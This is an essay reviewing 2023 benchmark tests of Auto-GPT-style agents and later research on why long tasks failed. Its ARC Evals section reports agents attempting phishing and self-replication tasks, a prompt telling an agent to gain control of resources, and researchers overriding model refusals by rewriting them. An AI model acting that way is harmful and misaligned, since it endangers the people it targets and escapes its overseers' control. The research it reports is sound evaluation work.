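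This is very close to the collection of services that Drexler had described in 2019, including small services that larger ones use. The people with perhaps the strongest motive to make a general agent work had spent almost eighteen months on it and then asked their users to lay out the steps. Mowshowitz had predicted in April 2023 that the most successful agents would be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded in both goals and methods". The change is limited as evidence for the demand claim, though, because neither of the company's posts reports a trial comparing the old agent with the new workflows.

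A company with investors also had reasons to sell workflows, however well general agents worked. The original program was free, and the people who ran it paid OpenAI. A hosted platform gave the company a service to charge for, and blocks gave it units to offer in a marketplace. Richards put the platform's code under a licence that forbids using it in competing products, and presented this as a way to share more than "a viable business model would usually permit". Workflow software was also an established market, and AutoGPT now publishes comparisons of its product with Zapier, Make and n8n. The company's post on agent blocks presented the change as progress, calling the modular approach a "crucial stepping stone" toward artificial general intelligence, with a few agents at the top directing hundreds or thousands below.

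Unreliable models would explain the switch just as well as a lasting advantage of services would. If unreliability was the reason, we would expect the company to have handed decisions back to the model as models improved, and to some extent it did. In 2026 AutoGPT was selling "a team of AI experts" with narrow jobs, including Max, which finds sales prospects, and Kai, which sorts the inbox. Customers can give work to an expert directly or leave the coordination to Otto, which AutoGPT calls "the generalist at the head of your team". They no longer need to build a workflow first, but they can use the block builder if they want to define the steps themselves.

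## How the agents scored in tests

Researchers were testing agents like Auto-GPT within about two months of its release. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and scoring rule. The tasks in the 2023 benchmarks ranged from buying one product in a simulated shop to carrying out a phishing attack. The scores are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, not today's models.

### Shopping and household chores

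Auto-GPT's best results came on short, well-defined tasks. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested agents built on its design in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size, and must search, open product pages, choose options and buy. A purchase counts as a success only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the request. The researchers used only 50 requests, partly because GPT-4 was expensive to run.

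The test compared the agents with models trained by imitation learning, which means learning to copy recorded demonstrations. These models were close to services in Drexler's sense, since one wrote search queries for the shop and another chose items and options. The Auto-GPT-style agent had no such training, only a description of the available actions with one to three examples. Running on GPT-4, it succeeded on 24% of the requests, against 22.7% for the best imitation model. With 50 requests, that lead is less than one purchase, so the result is effectively a tie. But the agent was limited to 20 steps, while the imitation models had 100. It also bought something in only 68% of cases, while the imitation models always did.

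The second test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. GPT-4 had a clear lead here, completing 65 of 134 games to the imitation model's 41, even though it again had fewer steps. The same scaffold completed only 11 games with Claude and 10 with GPT-3.5, the model that some of Auto-GPT's users were running.

These results count somewhat against the demand claim, because a general agent with no special training matched or beat models built for the job. The best results, however, came from combining the general agent with a specialized model. When Yang and colleagues added the imitation model's five best suggestions to GPT-4's prompt, GPT-4's success rate in WebShop rose to 32%. In ALFWorld, one suggestion per step raised GPT-4's rate only from 48.5% to 51.5%, and GPT-4 rejected most of the suggestions. GPT-3.5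 followed bad suggestions more readily, and its completed games fell from 10 to 4. The imitation model often got stuck even without a language model, going back to the same shelf or cabinet dozens of times, so going in circles was not peculiar to Auto-GPT.

### Minecraft, one part at a time

Minecraft is a video game with no fixed ending, in which players gather materials and make tools. They need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 agent for the game without changing the model's weights.

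Voyager's scaffold divides the work among several calls. One call proposes the next task based on what the agent has and what it has already done. Another writes a program for the task. The scaffold runs the program and sends back any errors and messages from the game. A separate GPT-4 call then judges whether the task is complete and suggests corrections. If the task is judged complete, the scaffold saves the program in a library for later programs to use. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to a different task.

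No existing language-model agent worked in Minecraft, so the researchers wrote their own version of Auto-GPT for comparison. It used GPT-4 to split a goal into subgoals and received the same errors and game messages, but it had no library, critic or call proposing suitable tasks. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. The table gives the average number of rounds before an agent made its first tool of each kind:

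| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Auto-GPT needed 92 rounds on average to make a wooden tool and only about two more to make a stone one, so it spent most of its time at the start of the chain of tools. These averages are rough because its runs varied greatly. Two other agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, never made even a wooden tool.

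The researchers then put the agents into a new world with empty inventories and asked for four items, including a compass and a bucket of lava. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and Auto-GPT in none. With Voyager's library, Auto-GPT succeeded in four. Voyager without the library still succeeded in 11, so the library explains only a small part of the gap. Both agents used GPT-4 to divide these tasks into subgoals, so the most likely explanation is Voyager's method of checking and correcting its programs.

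Replacing Voyager's proposed tasks with random ones also cut the number of different items it found by 93%, because it then attempted tasks it was not ready for. Removing the critic cut the number by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the programs, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. The task proposer still sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and the critic could miss evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

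Wang and colleagues had an interest in Voyager winning, and they had built the version of Auto-GPT that it beat. Their experiments with Voyager's own parts do not depend on that comparison. These experiments support Drexler's view that separate proposers and critics improve results, but not the idea that separate roles keep a system bounded. Voyager's overall goal was to discover "as many diverse things as possible", and no person chose among its plans. Dividing the work made Voyager better at pursuing this open-ended goal, while the game limited what it could affect.

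### A missing print command

In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared Auto-GPT with AutoGen, their software for building systems in which several agents exchange messages. They told Auto-GPT that its purpose was to solve maths problems and gave it two from the hardest level of a standard collection, with three attempts at each. With both systems running on GPT-4, Auto-GPT failed all six attempts, while AutoGen succeeded in five.

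Auto-GPT failed every time because the model wrote a program to calculate the answer but left out the command to print it, so the scaffold had no result to send back. The model never corrected this. On a third problem, a person gave each system a series of hints, and Auto-GPT still failed all three times, twice because of errors in running code.

The researchers then left Auto-GPT out of their main test, in which AutoGen solved 69.5% of 5,000 problems and GPT-4 alone solved 55.2%. Two problems are too few to judge Auto-GPT's mathematical ability, and the researchers were promoting a rival product. The failure is still informative, because a minor coding error that a person could fix in seconds was enough to make the whole loop fail.

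Wu and colleagues also used ALFWorld's 134 games, this time with GPT-3.5. A system with one agent to choose actions and another to carry them out succeeded in 54% of games. They then added a third agent that gave reminders, such as that the player must pick up an object before examining it, at the start and whenever the system proposed the same action three times in a row. Success rose to 69%, but the researchers had written the reminders after studying failed attempts, so part of the gain may come from fitting the system to this test. GPT-3.5 had succeeded in only 7.5% of games in the Auto-GPT-style scaffold, but its prompt there lacked examples of complete games, which AutoGen's prompt included.

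Another experiment in the same paper tested how well AutoGen spotted unsafe code, using 100 coding requests, half of them unsafe. Its score was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5 when a separate agent checked the code than when a single agent both wrote and checked it. That fits Drexler's advice to keep the critic separate from the system whose work it judges.

### Questions that need several steps

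*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One of the easier questions is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A harder one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the astronaut group he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space. Each question has one short answer, so software can grade it.

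The questions have three levels. Level 1 usually takes up to five steps and at most one tool, Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 can take any number of either. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
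| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |

People scored 92% overall. Auto-GPT's percentages correspond to 22 correct answers, 21 at Level 1 and one at Level 2, barely more than the 20 or so that GPT-4 got right without tools. The paper's text describes Auto-GPT as disappointing even at Level 1 compared with plain GPT-4, but its table shows Auto-GPT ahead there. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which lists results on GAIA's private questions, also shows Auto-GPT ahead at Level 1 and behind at Level 2.

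The bottom row of the table is particularly relevant to the demand claim. Plugins were tools that ChatGPT could use, such as a web browser or a program for reading files, and a person had to choose suitable ones for each question. This bounded service got about 68 questions right, three times as many as Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools. It also took well under a minute per question at Level 1, while Auto-GPT took nearly eight minutes, longer than people did. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the researchers picked the plugins carefully and these differed from Auto-GPT's tools. But on this evidence, someone in 2023 who wanted an answer had little reason to prefer the general agent. Scores have risen a great deal since. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on GAIA's public questions as of October 2025.

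### Working websites

GAIA's questions mostly require finding information. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether agents could make changes on websites. It used working copies of four kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code, with 812 tasks written for them. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map, and add the route to a file in the right code project. Programs check whether the requested change has happened.

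The researchers tested agents with a simpler loop than Auto-GPT's, not Auto-GPT itself. At each step, the model reads the current page, may write out some reasoning and picks one action, such as clicking a link or typing text. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task.

Some tasks could not be done, and the original prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 stopped on more than half of the feasible tasks and scored 11.7% overall. Removing the instruction raised the score to 14.4%, but the agent became worse at recognising impossible tasks.

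Success on one task did not guarantee success on similar ones. Many tasks were variations on a template, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues analysed. Copying one named code project, for example, is much easier than copying every project that belongs to Facebook, which requires repeating the operation many times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) put leading agents' scores at about 35–45% in June 2026, but *WebOperator* (2025) had already listed one at 53% six months earlier. Both predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they may not reflect current scores.

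### Tasks on the way to self-replication

The most open-ended test came from ARC Evals, which assessed AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used 12 tasks to test how close agents were to being able to make money, copy themselves onto new computers and adapt to problems along the way. The researchers considered these tasks easier than doing all of that in the real world.

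Three of the four agents tested ran on versions of GPT-4, and one ran on Claude. Their scaffolds resembled Auto-GPT's loop, and three let the model delegate work to new copies of itself. Two of the GPT-4 agents had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, eight times Auto-GPT's default limit, so a lack of context space cannot explain all of their failures.

Each of the four agents tried each of the 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded and three more partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a computer's files. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, finding a company's new employees and installing a language model on a rented server.

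The agents often made sensible plans but then failed to recover from a setback. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it did not complete. Another wrongly concluded that its login details for the phone service were invalid. An agent looking for the votes cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election did not scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait for the results. Agents also invented information, including names and email addresses for a company's employees, and left out essential details such as passwords when delegating work.

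The agents had particular trouble with facts about themselves. The Claude agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a failure. It guessed where the scaffold was stored without checking, and then tested its work with a command to stop it. The agent would have shut itself down if the real scaffold had been on that machine, but the researchers had put only a simulated one there.

In the longest run that Kinniment and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions trying to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers would have intercepted any email. The agent researched a different person with the same name, wrote an email based on that person's interests and made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. It then tried to find somewhere to host the page and got stuck clicking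 the wrong part of a hosting company's website.

The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but they declined to extend that conclusion to the next generation of models. They expected better scaffolds and further training to help. They already had a hint that further training helps, since the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version.

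### More steps or harder steps

Within a single benchmark, agents generally did worse as tasks grew longer. The clearest case is GAIA, where Auto-GPT's score fell from 14.4% at Level 1 to almost nothing at Level 2, while people's scores hardly changed. But the higher levels require more tools as well as more steps, so task length may not explain the whole drop.

Comparing benchmarks makes the number of steps look less decisive. GPT-4 completed nearly half of ALFWorld's games, which can take more than 40 actions, but only about a seventh of WebArena's tasks, which took people less than two minutes on average. In the ARC Evals study, some runs failed almost immediately. One agent stopped looking for its phone-service login after a single guess, and another gave up on finding new employees after one invalid command. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long task, but the agent is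 also more likely to meet an obstacle it cannot understand. None of these tests varied the number of steps while keeping the difficulty of each step the same, so they cannot separate the two effects.

The evidence that scaffolds mattered is stronger, because several tests used the same model, or versions of it, in different scaffolds. *MMAC-Copilot* lists FRIDAY, a later agent that also used GPT-4, at 24% on GAIA's private questions. *WebOperator* lists two GPT-4 agents on WebArena, one built with BrowserGym, a standard toolkit, and the other with AWM, which saves routines from earlier tasks for reuse.

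| Test | Model | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 | Auto-GPT style: 7.5% | AutoGen, three agents: 69% |
| Minecraft, new world | GPT-4 | Auto-GPT: 0 of 12 | Voyager: 12 of 12 |
| GAIA, private questions | GPT-4 | Auto-GPT: 5% | FRIDAY: 24% |
| WebArena | GPT-4 | BrowserGym: 15% | AWM: 35.5% |

The model versions, prompts and step limits were not always the same, so the sizes of these gaps are approximate, but the gaps are too large and consistent to dismiss. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by Auto-GPT's scores would have underestimated it. Even the better GPT-4 agents remained far behind people on GAIA and WebArena. A better model could matter as much as a better scaffold. In ALFWorld, changing the model within the same scaffold raised the number of completed games from 10 to 65. Changing the scaffold does not always help. In *Holistic Agent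 Leaderboard*, the newer GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on GAIA in both of the scaffolds tried.

### What the agents were told to want

The tests provide little evidence of whether an agent would stay within its limits. GAIA's software graded only the final answer, however the agent reached it. WebArena's agents could affect only copies of websites. In the ARC Evals study, a person checked actions that might affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the result instead of letting the agent act.

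The scores provide even less evidence about the model claim. In each test, the agent received its goal or task in a prompt, and the researchers measured how well it did. A model could fail for lack of skill whether or not it had goals of its own. Success would be just as ambiguous, since a perfect service also does what the prompt asks.

In the ARC Evals tests, both GPT-4 and Claude sometimes refused to do unethical tasks. The phishing run included ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. The researchers replaced each refusal with a sentence saying that the model would make a plan, which usually got it to continue. This suited their purpose, which was to find out what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. The refusals show that training had given the models a tendency that could work against the goal in the prompt, though not a robust one.

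The prompt for the simplest GPT-4 agent also included the ultimate goal "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". If that agent had started accumulating money and computers, it would have been following its instructions.

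## Why the long tasks failed

The poor scores of 2023 support the view that language models are services only if they came from a lasting limitation of the models. If they came from faults that engineers later fixed, they mostly reflect the technology of that year. The likely faults were small errors that accumulated, too little memory, poor feedback, crude scaffolds and a lack of training on long tasks. These overlap, because an agent with clear feedback can repair its errors before they accumulate. But each fault has a different remedy, and developers have since tried them all.

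### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Its chances are even when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so the task length at which this happens is n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will probably have failed by the fourteenth step, because its chance of getting fourteen in a row right is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

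| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

When p is close to 1, the even-odds length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent goes wrong on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage. An agent with p = 0.95 then behaves like one with p = 0.995, and its even-odds length rises from 14 steps to 138, although its first attempts are no better. (The formula ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

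People usually cite this arithmetic as a reason for pessimism. In March 2023, the month of Auto-GPT's release, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can manage. A new model could therefore be far better as an agent while seeming only slightly better at answering questions.

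The formula assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of an error is the same at every step whatever happened before. Auto-GPT's weather run looks like a counterexample. If its steps were independent, an agent that picked the wrong command would be no less likely to pick the right one next time, but Weather-Master kept choosing the same useless command even after its user objected.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

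METR, the successor to ARC Evals, has collected the largest body of data on this question. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

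In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple model fitted METR's early results. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord's model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

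People fit the constant-failure-rate model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate below 1% at around twelve hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, though he also noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

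In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the agents too. Hamilton (2026) had found a constant failure rate implausible, partly because a two-day task may be a different kind of challenge from a two-hour one. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, with an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 6% of the time, an agent with k = 0.6 about 20% of the time, and a person with k = 0.37 about 31% of the time. Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but their k had hardly changed.

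Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling failure rate on curves like METR's cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. For example, if an agent gets through each hour of half its tasks with 90% probability and each hour of the other half with 10% probability, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk never changes within any task.

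Zhao therefore put the same steps into tasks of different lengths. Each step was simple arithmetic: multiply the previous result by one number from a list and add another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 sets of 24 steps eight times at each of two lengths, first as complete chains and then as the first half of 48-step chains. It got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when they were part of a 96-step chain. In the longer chains, errors also came faster in the second half than in the first, the opposite of what we would expect from a falling failure rate.

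Sinha and colleagues found one reason for this by giving models a task that required no planning. The prompt listed common words and assigned each a number. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having answered every turn correctly.

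The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's past replies contained, the more it made at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest, plausibly, that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. They observed the same effect in agents on ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, three of the benchmarks on which Auto-GPT had performed poorly.

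Auto-GPT was very vulnerable to this effect because its prompts included its own recent replies. Each pointless code review made the history in its prompt look more like that of an agent that reviews code.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails because some tasks contain an obstacle that a model cannot get past. If errors were independent, repeated attempts at a task would often have mixed results. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. The arithmetic is a good guide to how much a small gain in reliability is worth, but agents' errors come in clusters, and an agent that gets stuck usually does not recover.

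### Limited memory

Auto-GPT's small prompts were a handicap on long research tasks, because an early search result could drop out of the prompt before the agent needed it. But they cannot explain the weather run, in which the goals never left the prompt, and the ARC Evals agents got stuck even with eight times as much space.

Context windows have since grown to a million tokens, but a model may still use text poorly even when it fits. In Zhao's experiment, doubling the length of the number lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-8B, a tiny fraction of what it could accept, yet the longer lists accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Asking for more steps without changing the lists made little difference for this model, though it mattered more for gpt-oss-20b. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter while the researchers inserted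 extra blocks of text into the context. The blocks harmed the counter much more than the model's handling of the current item.

Larger models cope better with long histories. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a history with no errors in it, those with more than 200 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The same models did worse when the history contained errors. So the quality of what the scaffold put into the window mattered, as well as the window's size. Removing old replies from the history helped models without special training in reasoning.

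### Poor feedback and self-checking

An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and understands what to do instead. Chen found that agents often got stuck when a command returned something unexpected. An agent that tried to open a tweet and got an "unauthorized" error did not realise it might need to log in. Another, planning a girl's birthday party, tried to read a file of her preferences that did not exist.

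Web pages were one problem. Auto-GPT did well when it started from a Google search, which returns short, tidy text, and worse when it opened an arbitrary page. The code behind a page is often long and messy, parts of the page may appear only after a program has run, and text alone doesn't show the layout that people use to find the right button. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later built agents that look at an image of the page. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Unreadable pages therefore did cause failures in 2023, and the problem was largely fixable. But most of the failures in Auto-GPT's maths test and weather run had nothing to do with web pages.

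Auto-GPT's designers tried to supply feedback by having the model criticise itself, both in each reply and, as Chen describes, in a further call that judged whether the proposed action was good. This check is weak because the critic is the same model and has no new information. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that prompting models to verify their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. Voyager's critic was much more useful, but it received the state of the game, which did not depend on the model's own assessment.

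In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues offer some evidence that adjusting to feedback is central to long tasks. They built simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared models' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software problems. Adaptability scores had a 0.95 correlation with SWE-bench scores. The results are preliminary, and better models tend to do better on everything, so the correlation does not prove that adaptability caused the higher SWE-bench scores.

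### Crude scaffolds

Other scaffolds had scored several times as high as Auto-GPT with the same models, but they mostly added memory, such as Voyager's library, and feedback, such as AutoGen's reminders. Blaming "crude scaffolds" therefore partly means blaming the faults described above and claiming that ordinary software could have fixed them.

Better scaffolds could only partly fix these failures. In the WebArena comparison, even the better GPT-4 scaffold succeeded less than half as often as people. Chen proposed many improvements to the scaffold, including better error handling, a smaller set of commands and a separate program to rank possible actions, but concluded that agents that truly worked would also require better models.

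Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had a strong incentive to get around this limit. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition planned from the start for agents that run for hours, but in its first year "the models weren't there yet". The page advertises the Claude model that Cognition now uses, so it is not a neutral source on whether models or scaffolds deserve the credit, but its account is consistent with the benchmark scores.

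### No training on long tasks

Neither stage of GPT-4's training rewarded it for completing a task of fifty steps. Most of the text it learned from was also finished work, such as working programs and published articles, with the mistakes and corrections left out. It had therefore seen few examples of someone realising at step 20 that step 12 was a mistake.

The model also never had to continue from its own errors during pre-training, because the text always came from someone else. When it runs in a loop, it continues from its own replies. Researchers had named this mismatch "exposure bias" years earlier, and Sinha and colleagues cite work from 2015 that proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. In the basic method, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the model takes actions in an environment, a reward function scores the outcome, and training changes the weights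 to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely. In end-to-end training, the reward depends on whether the whole task succeeds, so an attempt that goes wrong but recovers and finishes is rewarded, while a neat plan that ends in a loop is not.

AI companies began doing this on a large scale after the first wave of agents. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. Software can compute a verifiable reward, for example by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on a program. Karpathy observed that models trained this way had learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies. Auto-GPT used its prompt to get much the same behaviour from GPT-4, requiring a plan, reasoning and self-criticism, but GPT-4 had never received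 a reward for doing it well.

In 2023, Chen briefly suggested that developers might train models on records of agents at work, mainly to make agents faster and cheaper. The change that followed was larger and altered the model itself instead of the loop around it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to separate these explanations is to change only the model or only the scaffold. Sinha and colleagues came closest to the first kind of test. Given the same dictionary task and instructions, larger models kept going for many more turns but were no less susceptible to their own past errors. But when the Qwen3 models had trained reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

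Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not have this effect, and errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is especially relevant to Auto-GPT, which relied on such prompts. But the reasoning models also discarded their earlier reasoning after each turn, so they may have resisted old errors partly because they saw less of the past. Sinha and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not decide between them.

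They also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most a few. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one in every 10,000 additions. Writing out the reasoning explains some of these gains even without extra training, but models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning gained more.

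Adding numbers involves no choice of strategy, unlike running a business. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more realistic comparison, in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot was small, and it measured people and models working together, so it shows the value of a better model even when a person is there to catch its mistakes.

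Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is the closest thing to a test of scaffolds in 2026. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians had long wanted a version of the proof that a computer could check step by step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents directed by a researcher, Tianyi Peng, wrote one in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they produced 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

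Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the first attempts at this failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The remedy was a better scaffold, Prove2Me, which Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had built. The platform stores a shared map of which statements depend on which smaller ones, and an agent could request an unproved piece that was ready to work on. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so no single model could have held the whole project in its context.

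In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. It gave 1,000 agents a command line, a file editor, the proof checker, a shared store of code and an ordinary database. One agent led the other 999, and they used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens as the original run, and their proof was a seventh as long.

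The run shows that general-purpose tools can be enough for a very long task when the model is good. It doesn't show that elaborate scaffolds no longer matter, because Anthropic changed several things at once. The agents ran on a newer model, there were many more of them, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project. The scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. A database of tasks and notes is much like BabyAGI's to-do list and store of results, so the basic design of 2023 was workable, but the models of the time weren't good enough to make it work.

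Together, the comparisons suggest that scaffolds explain much of the difference between one GPT-4 agent and another, while better models explain most of the difference between the agents of 2023 and those of 2026. Of the improvements to the models, end-to-end training is the most likely reason agents can now recover from errors, because neither prompting for this behaviour nor making the models larger produced it. The evidence is still indirect, because companies changed their models' size, data and training together, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of training on long tasks from that of training on short maths and coding problems.

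### How task length grew

METR's time horizons are the best measure of the pace. Its first results showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. Counting back at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives roughly six minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. That roughly fits the agents of that spring, which could look up a few facts but rarely finished anything that would take a person an afternoon. The table's mid-2025 figures are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, and the last figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

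| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 6 minutes (from the trend) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

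The length of the tasks that models could complete therefore grew roughly a hundredfold in three years. METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Reliability is also a limit, since GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was only 25 minutes.

Time horizons also began to grow faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and links the change to companies' spending on reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also calls it plausible that reinforcement learning was catching up with pre-training in scale, and argues that this would be a one-off gain worth less than a year of the older trend. The timing fits the training explanation well, but other changes happened in the same years.

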